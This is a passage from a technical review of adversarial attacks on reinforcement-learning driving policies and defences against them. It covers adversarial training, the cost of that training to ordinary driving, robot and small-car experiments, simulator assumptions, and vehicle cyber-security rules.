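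However, we can infer little about a car's collision rate from an adversary's win rate at Go. A Go adversary can prepare a trap over a hundred moves or more, while a left turn lasts at most 30 steps. Physics limits what a hostile driver can do, and a car can often brake to avoid the worst outcome, whereas a Go player has to keep playing. The Go adversary also resembles a hostile driver more than a false sensor reading, because everything the Go program observes is true. The main lesson that carries over is that a policy that has stopped losing to its old opponents still needs to be tested against new ones trained against it.

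### Defences meant to cover several attacks

Robustness to one attack carries over partly to others often enough that adversarial training should not be dismissed. Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL against a gradient attack different from the one used in its training, and its action shifted by no more than 0.1 at the five observations they examined. In CAT's traffic scenes, much of the protection gained from training against hand-written attack rules also carried over to learned attack paths.

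In Freeway, the older defences gave some protection against SHIFT-O. When attacked at every step, the undefended policy scored 1.2 and the defended ones scored between 10 and 22. Some of those points may be due to the game rather than the defences, since a player who just keeps walking forward will often get across.

One way to improve transfer is to keep several policies and choose among them during use, so that no single policy has to handle every attack. PROTECTED, a 2024 method by Liu, Deng and colleagues, does this. As Sun and colleagues describe it, training searches repeatedly for a set of *non-dominated* policies, meaning that no policy in the set is at least as good as another against every attack and better against some. During an attack, the method shifts towards the policies that cope best with that attack.

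A car would have difficulty learning which policy to use. Its rewards during the journey give some evidence, but a sparse attack may need only three steps to cause a crash. Adaptation seems better suited to an attack that lasts for many episodes, such as sensor tampering that gradually makes a fleet of cars brake late. Judging a policy by near misses instead of waiting for collisions would also help.

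GRAD, which Liang, Sun and colleagues also published in 2024, deals with attacks in which the perturbation at each step depends on the previous one. It treats training as a zero-sum game in which neither side has complete information. The goal is an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its strategy alone. In the left turn, an attack linked across steps might first misplace an oncoming car by 1 metre, then slowly increase the error. A filter that detects sudden jumps would miss this, and training that treats each step separately would give little practice against it.

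Sun and colleagues point out that both methods focus on simulated MuJoCo robots, where training already takes more than 20 hours, and think the methods would require too much computation for image policies without further adaptation. That objection is weaker for a left-turn policy with only 26 inputs. Developers using either method would still have to choose in advance which perturbations to train on, and neither method was designed for false scenes like those in SHIFT.

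## Costs in ordinary driving and evidence from physical vehicles

Training a policy to withstand false readings makes it respond less to changes in its observations, but in ordinary driving most of those changes are real. A policy that allows for a 10-metre error in every distance has to keep a larger safety margin even when nobody is attacking it.

Suppose that oncoming cars reach a junction at random, on average one every two seconds, at 15 m/s. If a safe turn needs a gap of τ seconds, the share of gaps that are long enough is $e^{-\tau/2}$. Allowing for a 10-metre error adds 0.67 seconds, and the share falls to

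$$e^{-(\tau+0.67)/2}\approx 0.72\,e^{-\tau/2}.$$

The car therefore gives up about 28 per cent of the gaps it could have used. Better training cannot recover them if the policy's only input is the current reading.

Other costs are avoidable. They can arise when the network is too small to learn both ordinary driving and resistance to attacks, or when training includes so few unperturbed observations that the policy loses its ability to handle them. Most experiments measure avoidable and unavoidable costs together.

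### Adversarial training on a physical robot

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) measured how much adversarial training worsens the ordinary performance of a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about one metre. One network recognises the gestures, seen by a camera, that switch following on and off. A second network turns 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements. Both learned from labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning.

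The training method extends adversarial training from small perturbations to any set of inputs for which the designer knows the right answer:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}\mathcal{L}\big(z_j,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is the worst loss in each *safety domain* $D_j$, where the output should be $z_j$. For the laser network, the domains contain readings with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead, and the network must not choose a forward movement. At level 1, at least three neighbouring laser readings must show the obstacle. At level 2, one reading is enough, and level 3 also covers scenes with more open space around the obstacle. Interval bounds prove that the network obeys the rule.

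Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, using a threshold η for an unacceptable loss:

- A *transient error* is a loss above η at one input, although the loss is below η at every other input within a small distance.
- A *systematic error* is a loss above η at every input.
- A *conditional error* is an average loss above η in one region of inputs and below η elsewhere.

Driving policies can make transient errors, such as braking for no reason in a single frame, and conditional errors, such as failing only in narrow streets.

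The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, a network's expected loss is at least as high outside the safety domains as inside them. They argue that the new errors should appear near the domains' borders. The proof covers only differences between regions for the same network, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would have done better outside the domains. To test that, they ran each network through seven scenarios on the robot.

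| Network | Training | Accuracy on unperturbed validation data | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures | Ordinary | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| | Adversarial, ε = 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| | Adversarial, ε = 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Following | Ordinary | 84.7% | 7 of 7 scenarios passed |
| | Safety level 1 | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| | Safety level 2 | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
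| | Safety level 3 | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Here, ε is measured in steps on the 256-level brightness scale, so a person could not see a perturbation even at the larger budget. The gesture errors were spread across the scenarios, and Lechner and colleagues class them as transient. The laser network's errors were conditional, since at levels 1 and 2 it failed only while moving forwards. It also failed at the stricter levels in every scenario where it failed at level 1.

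The gesture network trained at ε = 2 lost accuracy and gained little robustness. It classified only 32.5 per cent of the perturbed training images correctly, about what guessing among three classes would achieve. The researchers had retrained only the last few layers of an existing network, which may not have been enough to make it robust. By contrast, training did protect the laser network. An attack could make the ordinary version drive forwards with a large object 10 centimetres in front of it, but the certified versions were provably immune to this.

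Nobody attacked the robot during the seven scenarios, so they show how much the training worsened ordinary driving but not which failures it would have prevented under attack. They are also only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because a policy trained that way can learn that slowing down makes a misreading less dangerous, while a network trained to copy labels does not.

### What had improved a year later

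*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) tested 456 models to find out whether newer techniques reduced the loss of accuracy that comes with robust training. The techniques included larger networks, vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions and stronger *weight decay*, which discourages large weights. Another was *adversarial weight perturbation*, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training.

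The gesture task results show how much the combination matters. The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on 459 new images, and accuracy under attacks with a budget of 8 brightness steps on the original validation images.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| | ε = 8 | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| | ε = 8, weight perturbation | 41.4% | 47.6% |
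| Small vision transformer | Ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| Large vision transformer | Ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| | ε = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| | ε = 8, weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

ResNet50, the type of network used in 2021, scored 41.4 per cent when trained with weight perturbation, the same score a network would get by answering "idle" to every image. The large transformer did well with the same training. It was 3 points more accurate than its ordinarily trained version, though about 5 points less accurate than the best ordinary network.

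Lechner and colleagues still conclude that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That seems too pessimistic for this last model, though the attack was a fairly simple gradient method and a stronger one might have lowered the model's result of 89.7 per cent.

The driving results support their conclusion better. The researchers trained networks on a human driver's recordings to predict road curvature from camera images, then let them steer in VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data. Each model drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. The training data contained only summer and winter.

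Most models that had no adversarial training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. At large training budgets, none of the adversarially trained models drove safely, although the larger network and the transformer did better than the others. Adversarial training against invisible pixel changes also worsened driving in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

Larger networks improved the certified laser controller by only a few points. None of the certified versions reached 80 per cent accuracy, the level the earlier robot tests suggested was necessary. The second study included no new runs on the robot.

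### Lost reward, lost speed and comfort

The largest loss in a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning comes from a study of lane changing in highway-env. In *Zeroth-Order Optimization Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Lane Changing Algorithms*, Zhang, Azad and colleagues (2023) attacked a DQN policy and a DDPG policy with a *zeroth-order* attack, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the policy's outputs. DDPG is an older relative of TD3 and controls acceleration and steering directly in this study. They then continued training both policies with the attack active at every step. The table gives average rewards over 100 episodes.

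| Policy | Before: no attack | Before: attacked | After adversarial training: no attack | After adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 310.6 | 108.2 | 149.3 | 111.1 |
| DDPG | 232.8 | 45.4 | 91.2 | 62.4 |

The DQN policy lost more than half of its ordinary reward and gained about 3 points under attack. The DDPG policy lost about 60 per cent and gained 17 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting to the perturbed observations.

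This is strong evidence against that training procedure, but not against adversarial training in general. The extra training was short, at 5,000 steps for DQN and 10,000 for DDPG, and every step was attacked. The attack was also large. The researchers tuned it to stay within 0.2, which is 20 metres if 1 stands for 100 metres. They report only rewards, so the results do not show whether the retrained policies crashed more or drove more slowly.

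Both left-turn methods, which use consistency constraints, completed every unattacked turn but drove more slowly than ordinary PPO. At the average speeds Wei and colleagues report, a vehicle takes 9.1 seconds to cover 100 metres with criticality-aware training and 7.7 seconds with ordinary PPO. At the speeds Fan and colleagues report, it takes 8.0 seconds with IGCARL and 7.7 seconds with their PPO policy. A driver would hardly notice the 0.3-second difference, but 1.4 seconds could matter at a busy junction.

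Slower driving could also explain part of the robustness, since a slow car has more time to correct a mistake, but it cannot explain all of it. In Wei and colleagues' tests at ε = 0.05, SAC-Lag averaged 11.7 m/s and crashed in half of its turns, while the criticality-aware policy averaged 10.9 m/s and crashed in 4.4 per cent. Testing an ordinary policy with its speed capped at 11 m/s would better show how much of the robustness comes from driving slowly.

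DARRL's crash rates without an attack differed greatly between the two left-turn studies, which suggests that the cost also depends on who implements the method. Overly cautious driving can have other causes, such as training against crashes that no driver could avoid.

Neither left-turn study includes comfort among its measures. The usual measure is *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes:

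$$j_t=\frac{a_{t+1}-a_t}{\Delta t}.$$

A consistency constraint applies to each step separately, so it does not limit jerk. If false readings push the acceleration up by 0.76 m/s² at one step and down by the same amount at the next, passengers feel a change of 1.5 m/s², although each shift is within IGCARL's limit. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that moderate shifts from random noise could make the ride unpleasant without causing a crash.

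### Training time and delay on the road

Both left-turn methods use 50 gradient steps to compute each perturbation. Attacking all 30 steps of an episode therefore takes 1,500 gradient calculations, or up to 4.5 million over IGCARL's 3,000 training episodes. Limiting the adversary to five attacks reduces this to 250 per episode. Each observation has only 26 numbers, so the calculations are small enough for one workstation with a single graphics card, which is what both groups used.

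Certified training can take much more computation. In the 2022 study, Lechner and colleagues trained the ordinary laser networks for 20 passes through the data and the certified ones for 2,000.

These burdens fall on the developer, and a robustly trained policy runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. But robustness may require a larger network. The enlarged driving network in the 2022 study had 7.7 million weights, compared with 440,000 in the standard one. Filters also add processing time to every decision.

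If the car reacts τ seconds late, its stopping distance is

$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking deceleration. At 15 m/s and 7.6 m/s², braking alone takes 14.8 metres. A delay of 10 milliseconds adds 15 centimetres, which is negligible, but a diffusion filter as slow as DP-DQN's would add more than 2 metres. With a filter that averages recent readings, the lag from averaging comes on top of the computing time.

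### Learned policies on small cars

Several groups have moved policies trained by reinforcement learning from a simulator to a small vehicle. In these papers, "robust" usually means that the policy can handle differences between the simulator and the vehicle, not that it can withstand an attacker.

*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) ran a PPO policy on a 1:12 scale car at ten decisions a second, with an overhead camera measuring the car's position. The "adversary" was a randomly simulated obstacle, which let the researchers test avoidance without damaging the car.

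*Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) used Duckietown, a model town with small camera-equipped robots. The real camera images differed from the simulated ones in lighting and viewing angle. The robot also had to process each image within a few milliseconds, whereas a simulator can pause while a slow policy computes an action.

F1TENTH cars are small racing cars with their own standard simulator. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) reports transferring a TD3 policy to a real car and racing it against another on a track two metres wide. The only change needed was lowering the top speed from 2 to 1.5 m/s, which shortens the braking distance by 44 per cent.

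Work on attacks in Duckietown has so far relied more on simulation. The Duckietown organisation describes a study by Abdullah Hosseini and Junaid Qadir in which false images and falsified rewards during training ruined a PPO policy. They left tests on the physical robot to future work. The left-turn results for IGCARL and criticality-aware training both come from the traffic simulator SUMO.

A defended policy that succeeded on a small car would still need testing at full size, because a small car can recover from late braking that would cause a full-size car to crash. At a braking deceleration of 7.6 m/s², a small car travelling at 1.5 m/s stops in 15 centimetres, about half the width of an F1TENTH car. At the same deceleration, a full-size car travelling at 15 m/s needs 14.8 metres, or several car lengths.

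### The simulator assumptions that matter most

For a policy that receives a list of distances and speeds, the most important assumption is probably that the list is exact until the attacker changes it. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) states a similar assumption, that its F1TENTH controller knows the vehicle's state perfectly. On a road, ordinary measurement errors use up part of the margin before any attack begins. Criticality-aware training lost much of its protection when ε rose from 0.05 to 0.07. If the software divides distances by 200 metres, that increase is only 4 metres, so a large tracking error could weaken the protection.

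The left-turn simulations allow a deceleration of 7.6 m/s², which requires a friction coefficient of almost 0.8. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4, stopping from 15 m/s takes about 29 metres instead of 15. A policy trained only on the simulated surface may accept gaps that are too short in the rain.

Researchers can vary such properties during training. *TC-Driver* (2022) adds noise to the tyre friction in the F1TENTH simulator so that the policy learns to follow its path with different amounts of grip. This technique, called *domain randomisation*, resembles training against disturbances, except that the changes are random rather than chosen by an adversary. The left-turn policies could also be trained with random measurement errors added to those the adversary chooses.

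For a camera policy, the scene's appearance probably matters more than distance errors or friction. Lechner and colleagues' autumn runs show that a policy can fail on unfamiliar scenery even when the simulator builds its images from real recordings.

### Company disclosure and vehicle rules

Demontis and colleagues write that companies such as Waymo and Tesla use reinforcement learning in their self-driving cars. This does not tell us whether either company has published tests of those policies under attack. An outsider judging a car's robustness would also need to know which decisions the learned policy makes and whether other software can overrule it. A policy that only proposes lane changes to a separate safety system is much less exposed than one that controls the brakes.

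UN Regulation No. 155 covers the cyber security of road vehicles in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It requires a manufacturer to run a cyber security management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, and test whether the protective measures work. It sets no perturbation budget or maximum collision rate for a learned driving policy. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how to support a claim that a system is safe enough.

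A manufacturer could therefore focus most of its security work on protecting the data link between the sensors and the policy from intruders. That would stop many of the attacks that researchers simulate, but not a misleading pattern beside the road or a hostile driver.
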